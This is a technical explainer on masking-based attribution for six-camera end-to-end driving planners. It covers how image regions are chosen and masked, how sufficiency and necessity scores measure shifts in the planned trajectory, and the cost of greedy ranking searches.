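# Input attribution for end-to-end driving planners: which cameras and image regions shape the planned trajectory

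## How a multi-camera planner works and what attribution asks of it

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that takes in images from the cameras around a car and outputs a planned trajectory, a short series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Input attribution methods are meant to find which parts of those images the trajectory depends on, by giving every part of every image a score. Together, the scores form an attribution map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap over the images.

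The demand for such maps comes from the design of these planners. An older, modular driving system uses separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and an engineer can inspect what passes between them. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the trade-off. A modular system is easier to trace and debug, but errors pass from one program to the next and accumulate. Training one network for the whole task avoids much of that but makes the system harder to trace. If such a network plans to brake, an engineer cannot tell from the trajectory alone whether the cause was a pedestrian, a red light or a shadow on the road.

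### One planning step

Six cameras each take a picture at the same instant. These pictures form the input x = (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽⁶⁾), which the planner P maps to a planned trajectory ŷ = P(x). The default model in *Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, takes images of 256 by 704 pixels and outputs six positions, half a second apart. It thus turns about 1.1 million pixels into twelve coordinates.

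An image encoder first processes each picture separately, turning its pixels into a coarser grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers that describe what is in each patch). The planner then merges the six views into one description of the surroundings, commonly in one of two ways.

UniAD (Hu, Yang and colleagues, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023) lays a grid, called a "bird's-eye view", over the ground around the car. It fills each cell with features from the places in the camera images where that patch of the world would appear. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drops the grid because it takes a lot of computation, and keeps a list of candidate objects instead. Each object has a feature vector and a box described by eleven numbers for its position, size, heading and velocity. The network places points around the box, projects them into the images and collects the features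 there. It handles lane dividers and road edges the same way, but with a chain of points instead of a box.

In SparseDrive, Sun and colleagues treat the car itself as an exception because none of its cameras can see it. They initialize its feature vector with an average over the front camera's features. This gives the front image a direct path to the plan that the other five images lack, so an attribution map that gives the front camera a high score may partly reflect this initialization.

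The final stage produces the waypoints, the individual positions of the trajectory. UniAD's planning module starts from a feature vector that represents the car and has already interacted with the vectors for other road users and the map. The module adds the route command, uses the combined vector to draw on the top-down grid once more, and decodes the result into waypoints. A numerical optimiser then pushes the waypoints away from cells where the network predicts another road user, while a second term keeps them close to the original plan. When Hu and colleagues switched this step on, the collision rate at three seconds fell from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, but the distance from the recorded human path at one second rose from 0.44 to 0.54 metres. Anyone attributing UniAD's trajectory therefore has to specify whether they mean the waypoints before or after the optimiser, because a region could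 matter for one set and hardly at all for the other.

### The inputs that are not pictures

These planners receive other inputs besides images. *S2Planner* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes images from three front-facing cameras together with the car's speed, forward acceleration, recent positions and headings, and a driving command. Lu, Zhou and colleagues call it a camera-and-ego-state planner and point out that leaving out LiDAR (laser range-finding) does not make a method image-only. Their network drafts its first rough trajectories from the car's motion and the command alone, and uses image features only to refine them.

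Ego status refers to measurements of the car's own motion, such as speed and acceleration. Planners differ in how they handle it. Sun and colleagues regard the true velocity as leaked information, so they supply the speed that the network predicted one frame earlier. Zhang and colleagues leave ego status out because earlier work found that planners rely on it too much.

The route command is simpler: turn left, turn right or go straight. *BEVCast* (2026) notes that in the most common test data, the command is derived from the recorded future using an earlier system's procedure. The command "turn left" therefore gives the planner a hint about what the human driver did next.

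Most of these planners also carry over information from earlier frames, either as old top-down features or as stored vectors for objects and past plans. An attribution test that hides a cyclist in the current image therefore does not remove what the network stored about the cyclist half a second earlier.

### The planners that recur

UniAD is the oldest planner that the attribution studies use. It chains modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy (which parts of the ground other road users will cover), all trained to serve the final plan. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point for that reason. UniAD is slow, at 1.8 planning steps per second.

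SparseDrive came a year later, and its small version runs about five times as fast. It produces several candidate trajectories with scores, keeps those that fit the route command, gives a score of zero to any that would hit another road user, and outputs the one with the highest score. Because the planner selects a single candidate, hiding part of an image to measure its influence can either shift the winning trajectory slightly or make a different candidate win, which causes the output to jump.

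*GenAD* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) builds a top-down grid as UniAD does and condenses it into vectors for road users, map elements and the car. Unlike UniAD, it then draws a random sample from a learned distribution of realistic trajectories and unrolls that sample one position at a time. Two runs on identical images can therefore produce different plans, so comparing a run with an image region to a run without it only makes sense if both use the same random draw.

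BridgeAD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the object-based representation and adds a more detailed memory. It keeps a separate vector for each future time step and stores these vectors for the past three frames. It then matches them by time step, so that an earlier plan for a given moment can inform the new plan for that moment.

Alpamayo 1 belongs to another class, vision-language-action models, which extend a large model of images and text to produce driving actions. The report on a model of the same name, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), describes training in stages. The model first learns general visual and language understanding of driving, then how to output actions, and then how to reason and align its reasoning with the rest of its output. Such a model can write out a reason for its plan. Attribution is still needed because the written reason is itself an output of the network, and whether it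 matches what moved the trajectory is an open question in each case.

### nuScenes, displacement error and two kinds of test

Nearly all the evidence on these planners comes from one dataset, nuScenes, which contains 1,000 recorded driving scenes of 20 seconds each. According to Zheng and colleagues, the recording car had a LiDAR sensor and six cameras covering the full circle (front, front-left, front-right, back, back-left and back-right). Annotators marked objects with three-dimensional boxes at two moments in each second of recording, and the dataset also includes road maps. The official split is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Attribution studies use the validation scenes, which contain roughly 6,000 annotated moments.

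The usual measure of a plan on this data is its distance from what the human driver did. If y*ₜ is the recorded position at step t and the plan has T steps, the average displacement error is

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − y*ₜ‖₂

or in words, the mean straight-line distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. The measure is crude. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the human waited behind it, while the planner goes around it on an empty road. Both are acceptable, and the planner gets a large error. A plan that strays one metre towards a kerb and a plan that strays one metre towards open road get the same score.

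Published error figures also follow more than one averaging convention, which complicates comparisons between papers. Zheng and colleagues report results for their own model, GenAD, under two conventions. The same network has an average error of 0.91 metres under one and 0.52 metres under the other, in which each figure is averaged over all the predicted frames.

Open-loop evaluation compares the planner's trajectories with a recorded drive. The planner receives the same images whatever it proposes, because they were recorded while a human drove. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) lists several advantages that have drawn researchers to this method, including that planners can be trained and tested on complex, varied traffic, which simulators often struggle to reproduce faithfully. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan moves the car, normally in simulation, so the next images depend on the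 plan and small errors can build up into large ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested BridgeAD this way in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that turns nuScenes recordings into dangerous situations. Without any correction of the trajectories afterwards, the small version of BridgeAD scored 65 per cent higher than SparseDrive.

Some benchmarks fall in between. NAVSIM, on which Lu and colleagues tested S2Planner, moves the car along the planned trajectory for four seconds while other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting. Lu and colleagues say that a NAVSIM score does not establish how a planner would perform in interactive traffic.

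Recorded data is enough for attribution, which concerns a single planning step and needs only the six camera images and a working copy of the planner. The limits of open-loop data still apply to any claim that a certain kind of reliance leads to bad driving.

### The question, stated exactly

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, the most direct attempt at attribution for six-camera planners, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask "which visual regions does the planner rely on to produce this particular trajectory?" The question covers only visual regions, so it excludes ego status, the route command and the stored past. It concerns the trajectory ŷ that the planner produced on this occasion, so an attribution map for it holds only for that moment. "Rely on" is a claim about the planner's behaviour, that the trajectory would have been different if the region had been different.

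Attribution doesn't use the recorded human path y*, so it cannot determine whether a trajectory is good. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their figures as proof that a planner is safe. A planner might stay in its lane by following a row of parked cars while ignoring the lane markings, which would work on that street but not on one without parked cars. A planner might also respond to the right pedestrian but misjudge her speed and plan a trajectory that leads to a collision.

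A second, more tempting mistake is to judge a heatmap by whether it marks what a person would have looked at. At a junction, a human driver looks at the traffic light, but a planner may get the same information from the brake lights of the car in front. A correct map would then mark the brake lights, and the missing traffic light would not be an error in the attribution method. Trusting a map because it marks the traffic light is probably a worse mistake, since an attribution method that favoured bright, high-contrast objects would produce the same map for a planner that ignored traffic lights.

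### Gradients, attention weights and masking

Methods for computing the scores fall into three families, based on gradients, masking and attention. Atakishiyev and colleagues group the same computations slightly differently in their overview, classing gradient and masking methods together as post hoc explanations and treating attention as part of the model.

A gradient method works backwards through the network, from output to image, and scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to a very small change in that pixel. An attention method takes its scores from the weights that the network's attention layers use to mix features, so a larger weight means a higher score. A masking method replaces a region with a fixed filler, runs the planner again and scores the region by how far the trajectory moves.

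Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass covers every pixel, but they measure the effect of only a tiny change. Testing whether a planner relies on a pedestrian requires removing the pedestrian from the image, not making the pedestrian's pixels slightly brighter. Gradients also miss part of how the planners above make decisions. SparseDrive, for example, selects the candidate with the highest score, and a gradient through that candidate doesn't show how close another came to being selected.

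The planner already computes attention weights, so using them for attribution takes no extra computation. But UniAD's planning module attends to cells of the top-down grid, and each cell already blends features from the images and from earlier frames. Tracing a cell back to a patch of one camera image requires further assumptions at every layer. Yang and colleagues don't use attention for attribution because it may not match the evidence behind a decision, especially in planners with many components.

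Masking needs no access to the network's internals. It also accounts for every step between the pixels and the final trajectory, including UniAD's optimiser and SparseDrive's choice among candidates, because it compares only the final outputs. This is the main reason work on multi-camera planners tends to use it. However, masking requires many runs, and it is unclear how a planner behaves on images with parts missing.

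### From one camera to six

Attribution in driving began with a much smaller problem than explaining a multi-camera planner. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues trained a network on images from a single forward-facing camera to output only a steering angle. Heatmaps for this type of network, including theirs, overlay one image of the road and explain one steering angle.

In his dissertation *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, Chalom (2024) rebuilt the set-up of Bojarski and colleagues with six different networks and applied Grad-CAM, a gradient method that scores patches of a network's feature maps instead of single pixels. He then combined the heatmaps with labels for the kinds of object in each image to see which kinds each network responded to. By his analysis, three of the six networks had learned something meaningful about the scene and three had not.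 Two deliberately simple networks scored well on the training data but poorly on other data, and their response to the labelled parts of the scene was close to zero. The heatmaps therefore agreed with a failure that showed up independently on new data. This is better support than heatmaps usually get, although the study covered only six small networks on an easy task.

According to Lu and colleagues, early steering networks could handle only simple situations, so researchers added route commands, more cameras and attention layers. Attribution research was slower to change. Yang and colleagues describe earlier attribution work on driving as mostly limited to simplified models that pick from a few classes. This is close to ordinary image classification, the task most attribution methods were designed for.

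Unlike a classifier that takes a single image, a six-camera planner takes several views of one scene. A van at the edge of the front image may well continue into the front-left one, so the planner can still detect it when it is hidden in only one view. Attribution scores also have to be comparable across cameras, so that a patch of road behind the car can be ranked against a patch ahead of it.

A planner's output also differs from a classifier's. A classifier outputs a probability for a class such as "cat", and a region matters if hiding it lowers that probability. A planner outputs a continuous path over three seconds, which has no equivalent single number, so researchers have to choose how to measure a change. They could measure a shift to the side, a later stop, or the total change over all waypoints. Yang and colleagues use the distance between the new trajectory and the original one,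 which is reasonable, though a single distance cannot distinguish a swerve from a delay.

Running the planner on many masked inputs is slow. At UniAD's 1.8 steps per second, a thousand masked versions of one moment take more than nine minutes, and a thousand is not many when six images divide into hundreds of regions that can matter in combination. Yang and colleagues timed three masking methods on the same moments. Their own method was the fastest, and it needed about 174 seconds per moment for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. At the UniAD rate, the roughly 6,000 moments of the nuScenes validation set would take one machine about three months.

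## Masking image regions and measuring the change in the trajectory

Masking parts of the camera images and measuring how far the trajectory moves requires deciding what counts as a part of an image, what to paint over it, and how to measure the change in a path made of six waypoints. These choices, which Yang and colleagues make in the first half of their method, determine what the finished map can mean.

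### From pixels to regions

Hiding a single pixel barely affects a planner that takes in about a million of them, so the method has to hide larger regions. Yang and colleagues used the SLICO algorithm to divide each camera image into superpixels, small connected patches of similar colour.

SLICO is a variant of SLIC, which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues introduced in *SLIC Superpixels* (2010) to divide an image into compact, evenly sized patches that follow its edges. SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. It starts from seeds on a regular grid and groups pixels around them (Achanta, 2017, *Superpixels and Polygons*). It assigns each pixel to the nearby seed it most resembles in colour and position, moves each seed to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps.

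SLIC requires the user to set the number of patches and a compactness factor, which controls how much position matters relative to colour. High compactness gives near-square patches, and low compactness gives irregular ones that follow edges closely. SLICO sets the compactness automatically. *SLICO Superpixels*, a C4DT catalogue entry from the Swiss university where SLIC originated, describes the resulting patches as compact and uniform in size in both textured and plain parts of an image. This suits road scenes, where blank tarmac often lies next to a cluttered pavement.

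The patches follow colour, which is only loosely related to objects. A white van splits into several patches, while a pedestrian's dark coat may share a patch with the dark hedge behind it. Any score for that patch then covers both the pedestrian and the hedge.

The number of regions therefore matters, and Yang and colleagues do not state it. An earlier paper, *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024), divides an image into 100 regions by default to explain object detectors. At the image size of BridgeAD's default model, 256 by 704 pixels, each region would cover about 1,800 pixels, equivalent to a square 42 pixels on a side. A distant traffic light is smaller than that, so it would share its score with the background behind it.

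Smaller regions help somewhat, but each extra region adds model runs. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, tested 36, 50 and 64 regions per image with EAGLE, a method that explains the text produced by image-and-language models. The insertion score, which measures how quickly the output returns as regions are added in ranked order, rose from 0.687 with 36 regions to 0.701 with 64. The deletion score, which is measured as regions are removed in the same order, showed no clear trend.

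Yang and colleagues then pool the regions of all six images into one candidate set:

V = V⁽¹⁾ ∪ V⁽²⁾ ∪ … ∪ V⁽⁶⁾

V pools the patches from all cameras, so a subset S can contain one patch from the front image and two from the back-left image, and a single ranking covers every patch. This ranking can show that a whole camera is unimportant. Separate rankings for each camera could not, because some patch of the rear image would always rank first in its own list, even if hiding it moved the trajectory by only a centimetre. Pooling also means that a car visible in two overlapping images appears in V at least twice, as unrelated regions.

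### What goes in place of the hidden pixels

For any set of regions S, the masked input x_S keeps the pixels inside S and replaces every other pixel, in all six images, with a fixed baseline value. Running the planner on this input gives the trajectory ŷ(S) = P(x_S). The reverse test masks S and keeps everything else, which gives ŷ(V∖S), so each set requires two runs.

Everything except the current images has to stay the same between runs, including the speed, the route command and the features stored from earlier frames. The stored features are the easiest to get wrong, because a planner with a memory adds each masked image to it. The experimenter has to restore a saved copy of the memory before every run, or earlier masks will affect later results.

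Yang and colleagues do not state the baseline value they use to fill hidden regions. They take the idea of attribution as a choice among subsets of regions from *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which fills hidden patches with zeros. Even a baseline of zero would be ambiguous, because networks commonly subtract an average colour from every pixel first, so a zero is black if written before that step and dull grey if written after it. A planner might respond to a black image as it does to night or a covered lens, and to a grey one as it does to fog. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the baseline, and a different guess could change the ranking.

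Filling a masked region with any flat color also produces an image unlike those in training, which can itself change the planned trajectory. *What Do They See?* (2026) therefore replaces removed objects with realistic background.

Some gradient methods need a baseline too. *TuringPAI* (Wu et al., 2026) uses Integrated Gradients to explain a seven-camera driving model from the carmaker XPeng. This method adds up the gradient of the output at each pixel along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. The resulting maps highlight plausible objects, such as the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic signal. But the paper uses the maps to compare two image encoders qualitatively and shows two scenes in the main text, so they provide little evidence about whether Integrated Gradients is more accurate than masking.

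Joining camera images before processing them also complicates masking. Lu and colleagues feed S2Planner's three front-facing views to the encoder as one long picture, and list attention across the seams as a limitation. Hiding a patch near a seam can change the features computed for the neighbouring camera, so the patch's effect can't be attributed solely to the camera that recorded it.

### Sufficiency, necessity and their sum

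The first of the two runs measures sufficiency, which is how closely the planner reproduces its original trajectory ŷ from S alone:

F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖₂

The minus sign makes higher better. A score of zero means that the regions in S are enough to reproduce the plan exactly. Necessity measures how far the trajectory moves when S disappears:

F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖₂

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Read literally, the formula treats a trajectory as a single list of twelve coordinates, so if all six waypoints shift by one metre, the distance is √6, or about 2.4 metres. Averaging the distance over waypoints would give one metre. The literal reading is probably right, because Yang and colleagues write the averaging out in full when they define displacement error. The two readings can also rank regions differently,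 because squaring gives more weight to a large shift in one waypoint than to small shifts in all of them.

The total score is a weighted sum:

F(S) = λ_suf F_suf(S) + λ_nec F_nec(S)

Yang and colleagues don't report the values of the two weights. In *Less Is More*, Chen and colleagues set all weights to 1 by default, and the EAGLE score is an unweighted sum.

All three earlier methods use a version of this pair, but with outputs other than a trajectory. *Less Is More* compares the features of the masked image with those of the target. The visual search method of Chen and colleagues multiplies the overlap between the detected box and the target box by the detector's confidence. EAGLE uses the probability of each word. These quantities have a natural maximum, so a reader can tell whether a score is high. A distance in metres has no natural maximum, so whether F = 2 is large depends on how far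 the trajectory could have moved.

Sufficiency and necessity can each be misleading on their own, so it helps to use both. On a straight, empty road, a planner may plan straight ahead when shown only one patch of tarmac, but it may do the same with any of a dozen other patches. Each patch has high sufficiency, even though the plan depends on none of them in particular. Yang and colleagues describe such regions as redundant background. Necessity can mislead because a blanked-out patch in the middle of the lane may look like an obstacle and make the plan swerve. The patch then has high necessity even if its original content gave the planner no useful information. Measuring sufficiency would expose this, because keeping only that patch would bring the plan no closer to the original.

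Some evidence supports combining sufficiency and necessity, though it comes from image captioning rather than driving. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE with each half of its score switched off. Sufficiency alone did almost as well as the full score on insertion (0.698 against 0.701) but clearly worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.525 against 0.460). Necessity alone did almost as well on deletion (0.461) but worse on insertion (0.618). This is partly to be expected, because insertion measures much the same thing as sufficiency, and deletion much the same thing as necessity. Still, the full score did about as well on each measure as the better half alone. Yang and colleagues publish no comparable test for planners.

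### A worked example

Suppose blanking all six cameras moves the plan by D = 4 metres, and both weights are 1. Keeping only region A visible leaves the plan 1 metre from the original, and removing A from the full images moves the plan by 3 metres, so F(A) = −1 + 3 = 2. Keeping only region B visible leaves the plan 3.5 metres from the original, and removing B moves it by 0.5 metres, so F(B) = −3.5 + 0.5 = −3.

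| Regions chosen | Gap when only these remain (m) | Shift when these are removed (m) | F | Gain over choosing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Choosing nothing scores −4, and B improves on that by 1, so B's negative score does not mean that it works against the plan. A region can also lower the score. Keeping only a pedestrian on a blank background, for example, might make the planner swerve further from the original trajectory than it does with no image at all. The pedestrian's region would then have a negative gain unless its necessity made up for this.

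In a different scene with the same D, the plan depends entirely on one car. The car stands where the views of two cameras overlap, so it appears at the right edge of the front image and the left edge of the front-right one. Either view of the car is enough to reproduce the plan, so each has a gap of 0 when kept alone. Neither is necessary, since masking one leaves the other, so each also has a shift of 0. Each view scores F = 0 on its own, and the two together score F = 4.

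A ranking by sufficiency alone would give the first view chosen a gain of 4 and the other view nothing. The views are equally good, so chance would decide which camera looked essential and which looked useless. A ranking by necessity alone could not pick out either view at the first step, because hiding just one of them has no more effect than hiding a patch of sky. With the combined score and equal weights, the first view raises F from −4 to 0 and the second raises it from 0 to 4. Both cameras get a gain of 4, which matches their equal value.

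It is fair only because the weights are equal. With λ_suf = 1 and λ_nec = 0.25, the gains become 4 and 1, and a coin toss again decides which camera appears four times as important as the other, which is a good reason to publish the weights.

Duplicated evidence also scores lower than one might expect. Either view of the car is enough on its own to reproduce the plan exactly, yet each scores 0. Region A in the earlier scene scores 2, even though the plan produced from A alone is a metre off.

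With equal weights, the sum F also does not distinguish two regions that duplicate each other from two that work only as a pair. For example, a planner might give way only if it detects both a give-way sign and an approaching cyclist. Keeping either one alone leaves the full gap of 4 metres, and removing either one moves the plan by the full 4 metres. Each region therefore scores −4 + 4 = 0, and the two together score 4. These totals, and the gains, are the same as for the two views of the car. The distinction matters when a camera is blocked, because only a duplicated region has a backup. A map should therefore store F_suf and F_nec as well as their sum, which requires no extra runs because every run already produces the two parts separately.

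### How much there is to attribute

Yang and colleagues rank regions one at a time and score each by its marginal gain, which is the change in F when the region joins those already chosen. Over a complete ranking, these gains add up to a fixed total. Yang and colleagues do not state this result, which is derived here using only their definitions.

Write the ranked regions as v₁, …, v_N, and let S_r be the set of the first r of them. The gain of region v_r is g_r = F(S_r) − F(S_{r−1}). When the gains are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

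Σ g_r = F(V) − F(∅)

Let D be the distance between the original trajectory and the one the planner produces when every camera is blank. When S is empty, the kept image is completely blank and nothing has been removed, so F_suf = −D and F_nec = 0. When S contains every region, the kept image is complete and the removal run is the blank one, so F_suf = 0 and F_nec = D. Therefore

Σ g_r = λ_nec D − (−λ_suf D) = (λ_suf + λ_nec) D

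In the worked example the total is 2 × 4 = 8. If A comes first, its gain is 6, leaving 2 for all the other regions. If B came first, its gain would be 1, leaving 7. The order changes how the regions share the total, but the total doesn't depend on the order or the number of regions. This gives a quick check on an implementation. If the gains of a complete ranking don't add up to (λ_suf + λ_nec)D, there is a bug, or the planner gives different outputs for the same input. The gains of a ranking that stops early may add up to less than the total, or to more if some later gains would have been negative.

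The check relies on scores adding up to a known total, so it doesn't work for every related method. The earlier visual search method of Chen and colleagues has no such total, because it gives the top region a fixed starting value and each later region the previous region's score minus the absolute value of the later region's own gain. The check does work for Integrated Gradients, whose pixel scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

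The total matters most when D is small. Suppose a car is cruising along a straight road, the planner's inputs include the car's speed and a "go straight" command, and blanking all six cameras moves the plan by only 10 centimetres. Several hundred regions then share a total gain of 20 centimetres. If one region gets 15 centimetres, it has 75 per cent of the total, the same share that A had with 6 metres out of 8. Heatmaps usually scale their colours to the largest value, so the two regions look equally important even though A has a large effect on the trajectory and this region has almost none.

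Before computing statistics from their maps, Yang and colleagues divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of absolute values over all cameras and pixels, so that each map adds up to 1. This makes the shapes of maps from different moments comparable but discards D. A map from a moment when the images barely affect the trajectory then counts as much as one from a moment when they determine it. Publishing D with each map would fix this and require only one extra run.

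A small D can mean that the images had little effect on the plan, or that they had strong effects that cancelled out. Chen and colleagues warn against judging whether a word depends on the image by comparing the full image with no image at all, because the word's probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image appear. Similarly, a planner shown only a lorry parked half in the lane may plan to swerve by 3 metres, then return to the trajectory it planned with no image once the rest of the scene shows that the lane is wide enough. D is then close to zero even though the images affected the plan. The sum of the absolute gains distinguishes the two cases. It is also tiny in the first case and much larger than D in the second, where the normalised map consists mostly of the effects that cancel out.

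The attribution map also depends on what the planner does when its images are blank. D measures the distance from that default behaviour, so attribution can mark only the evidence that moves the plan away from it. If a planner with blank images keeps going straight at its current speed, a clear road ahead will get no attribution, although a human driver would give the clear road as the reason for continuing. If another planner stops when its images are blank, D will be about 30 metres at the end of a three-second plan at 10 metres per second, and the map will mark whatever keeps the planner moving. The two planners could drive identically with their cameras working and still produce very different maps. The filler colour can also change the default, which is another reason to state it.

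### What a single distance hides

The L2 distance can be the same for very different changes in a trajectory. For example, hiding one region might make the plan end 2 metres short, while hiding another might make it end 2 metres to the left. If the changes at the earlier waypoints also match in size, both regions have the same necessity. On an open road, ending 2 metres short is harmless, but ending 2 metres to the left may put the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

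An undivided L2 distance gives equal weight to changes along and across the direction of travel, so if plans vary mostly in speed, the map will mostly show what affects speed. One remedy is to split the change at each waypoint, Δ_t = ŷ_t(S) − ŷ_t, into a part along the original direction of travel and a part across it, and to compute F from one part at a time. Prediction errors are already split this way. Wu and colleagues report that, over six seconds, their compact model has an average error of 0.16 metres across the direction of travel and 0.99 metres along it. They count a plan as a miss if it ends more than 0.5 metres off sideways or more than 4 metres off lengthways. The benchmark described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also has separate limits for the two directions, and according to *ModeSeq* (2024) the lengthways limit is twice the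 sideways one. Under both sets of limits, a metre of sideways error counts for more than a metre of lengthways error.

A signed target, such as the distance the plan covers in three seconds, also shows whether a region shortens or lengthens the plan. A red light shortens it and a green light lengthens it, so they get opposite signs, whereas the L2 distance gives both a positive necessity. The sign is useful for investigating an unexplained emergency stop, because the regions that shortened the plan would be hard to pick out on a map of everything that changed it. Saved trajectories are enough to recalculate the scores for an existing ranking, but finding the best ranking for the new target requires new planner runs.

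The L2 distance also depends mostly on the end of the plan, because small changes grow over time. If hiding a region slows the car by a constant half a metre per second, the six waypoints fall short by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 metres. The last waypoint contributes 40 per cent of the squared distance, and the first two together contribute about 5 per cent. If hiding the region instead changes how hard the car brakes, the shortfall grows with the square of time, and the last waypoint's contribution rises to 57 per cent. A car in traffic normally follows only the beginning of a plan before the next one replaces it, so a map based on L2 distance may mostly show which regions affect the part of the plan that the car will never drive.

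Dividing each waypoint's change by the time elapsed would correct for this, since a constant change in speed would then count equally at every step. *ModeSeq* makes a similar adjustment for time. The Argoverse 2 benchmark for predicting the motion of road users allows an error of 2 metres at the sixtieth time step, and *ModeSeq* reduces this limit in proportion for earlier steps. A simpler option is to make one map for the first second and another for the rest of the trajectory.

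The same proportional change in a plan also produces a larger displacement at higher speed. A plan that is 10 per cent slower falls 4.5 metres short after three seconds at 15 metres per second, but only 0.9 metres short at 3 metres per second. Yang and colleagues note that faster motion mechanically inflates displacement error in the same way. This doesn't affect comparisons between regions at a single moment, because every region is tested at the same speed. But it distorts comparisons of D between moments, and motorway scenes will dominate an average of raw gains over a whole drive.

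The Waymo benchmark scales its limits with speed to avoid penalising faster road users too heavily, according to its paper. *ModeSeq* gives the scaling factor as 0.5 below 1.4 metres per second, rising linearly to 1 at 11 metres per second and staying there at higher speeds. The limits double while the speed rises almost eightfold, so the scaling only partly corrects for speed. For attribution, D is probably easier to interpret as a fraction of the distance the plan covers. A D of 10 centimetres is negligible on a 30-metre plan but not on a plan to creep forward by half a metre.

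L2 distance can also mislead for planners that choose among candidate trajectories, such as SparseDrive, because a small change in score can switch the choice. If two candidates end 3 metres apart and score 0.51 and 0.49, hiding a region that lowers the leading score by 0.03 makes the other candidate win, and the trajectory jumps by 3 metres. If the scores had been 0.90 and 0.10, hiding the same region would have left the choice unchanged. The region contributes equally to the leading score in both cases, but the L2 distance is 3 metres in the first and almost zero in the second.

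A better target here is the margin, the winning candidate's score minus the runner-up's. It changes gradually as regions are masked and shows which regions favour one manoeuvre over the other, even when the winner stays the same. Measuring it requires access to the candidate scores, which removes one of the advantages of masking. The candidates must also stay recognisable from run to run. S2Planner, by Lu and colleagues, adjusts its candidates in several stages, using image features sampled around their waypoints, so masking the image changes the candidates themselves as well as the choice among them. An experimenter would have to track each candidate from its initial version, and it may help to report how far each candidate moves alongside the margin.

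GenAD samples its trajectory at random. Reusing the same random draw in every run removes the noise, but the resulting map then applies only to that draw. Another draw might pass an obstacle on the other side and depend on other regions. Testing each masked image with many draws gives a more general answer, but averaging the trajectories can mislead. If half the draws pass a parked car on the left and half on the right, their average goes through the car. It is safer to measure the proportion of draws that pass on the left, or a distance between the full sets of masked and unmasked trajectories. Repeating the unmasked run with different draws also shows how much the plan varies when nothing is hidden, and gains smaller than that variation are unreliable. Yang and colleagues measured 174 seconds per moment for GenAD, so twenty draws would take about an hour for a single map.

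## Coarse-to-fine search for the regions that matter

The score F rates one set of regions at a time. An attribution map also needs a ranking of all the regions, and there are far too many rankings to try them all. Ten regions can be put in about 3.6 million orders. For 300 regions, or fifty per camera, the number of orders has 615 digits.

### Ordered subset selection and greedy search

Yang and colleagues define the best ranking π as the one that maximises

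Σ_r F(π₁:ᵣ), with at most K regions in π

where π₁:ᵣ is the set of the first r regions. Adding up the scores for every r, and not just the last, favours rankings that reach a high score early. If two rankings contain the same ten regions but one starts with the pedestrian who made the car brake and the other ends with her, the full sets score the same, but the first ranking has the larger sum. Yang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

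Greedy search is the usual shortcut. It computes F for each region on its own and ranks the region with the highest F first. It then tries adding each remaining region to those already chosen, keeps the one that raises F most, and repeats until no regions are left. Each region's attribution score is its marginal gain in F.

Ranking all N regions takes N evaluations of F in the first round, N − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of N(N + 1)/2, or 45,150 for 300 regions. Ranking only the first k regions takes kN − k(k − 1)/2 evaluations, according to Chen and colleagues, so ranking the first 30 of 300 would take 8,565. That is about four-fifths fewer evaluations, but it leaves 270 regions without a score.

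Fully ranking 300 regions for a single moment takes 90,300 planner runs, at two runs per evaluation. UniAD runs 1.8 planning steps per second, so this would take about 14 hours.

### Earlier searches on other models

Greedy ranking of image regions began with image recognition models, which need much less compute to run than a planner. In *Less Is More*, Chen and colleagues tested it on two sets of face photographs and one of birds. To form the regions, they ranked small square patches using a heatmap from a second attribution method, then grouped patches with similar ranks, even if they were in opposite corners of the image. The greedy search then selected a fixed number of regions. On correctly recognised images, its insertion score was on average 2.5 per cent better than that of HSIC-Attribution, a method based on random masks. The advantage was larger on images the model got wrong.

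The extended version of this work, LIMA, forms regions directly from the image, for example with superpixels, so a poor heatmap no longer affects them. Chen and colleagues also made the search fill the ranking from both ends. Each round puts the best remaining region at the front, then chooses one of that round's eight worst candidates for the back. For 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225. They tested LIMA on eight large pretrained models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and on data that included lung tissue and sound recordings. The search was 1.6 times faster than plain greedy search, but the number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions.

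Visual Precision Search applied plain greedy search to object detectors. For 100 regions, it needs 5,050 evaluations of two model runs each, or 10,100 runs in total. EAGLE then applied greedy search to models that generate text about an image.

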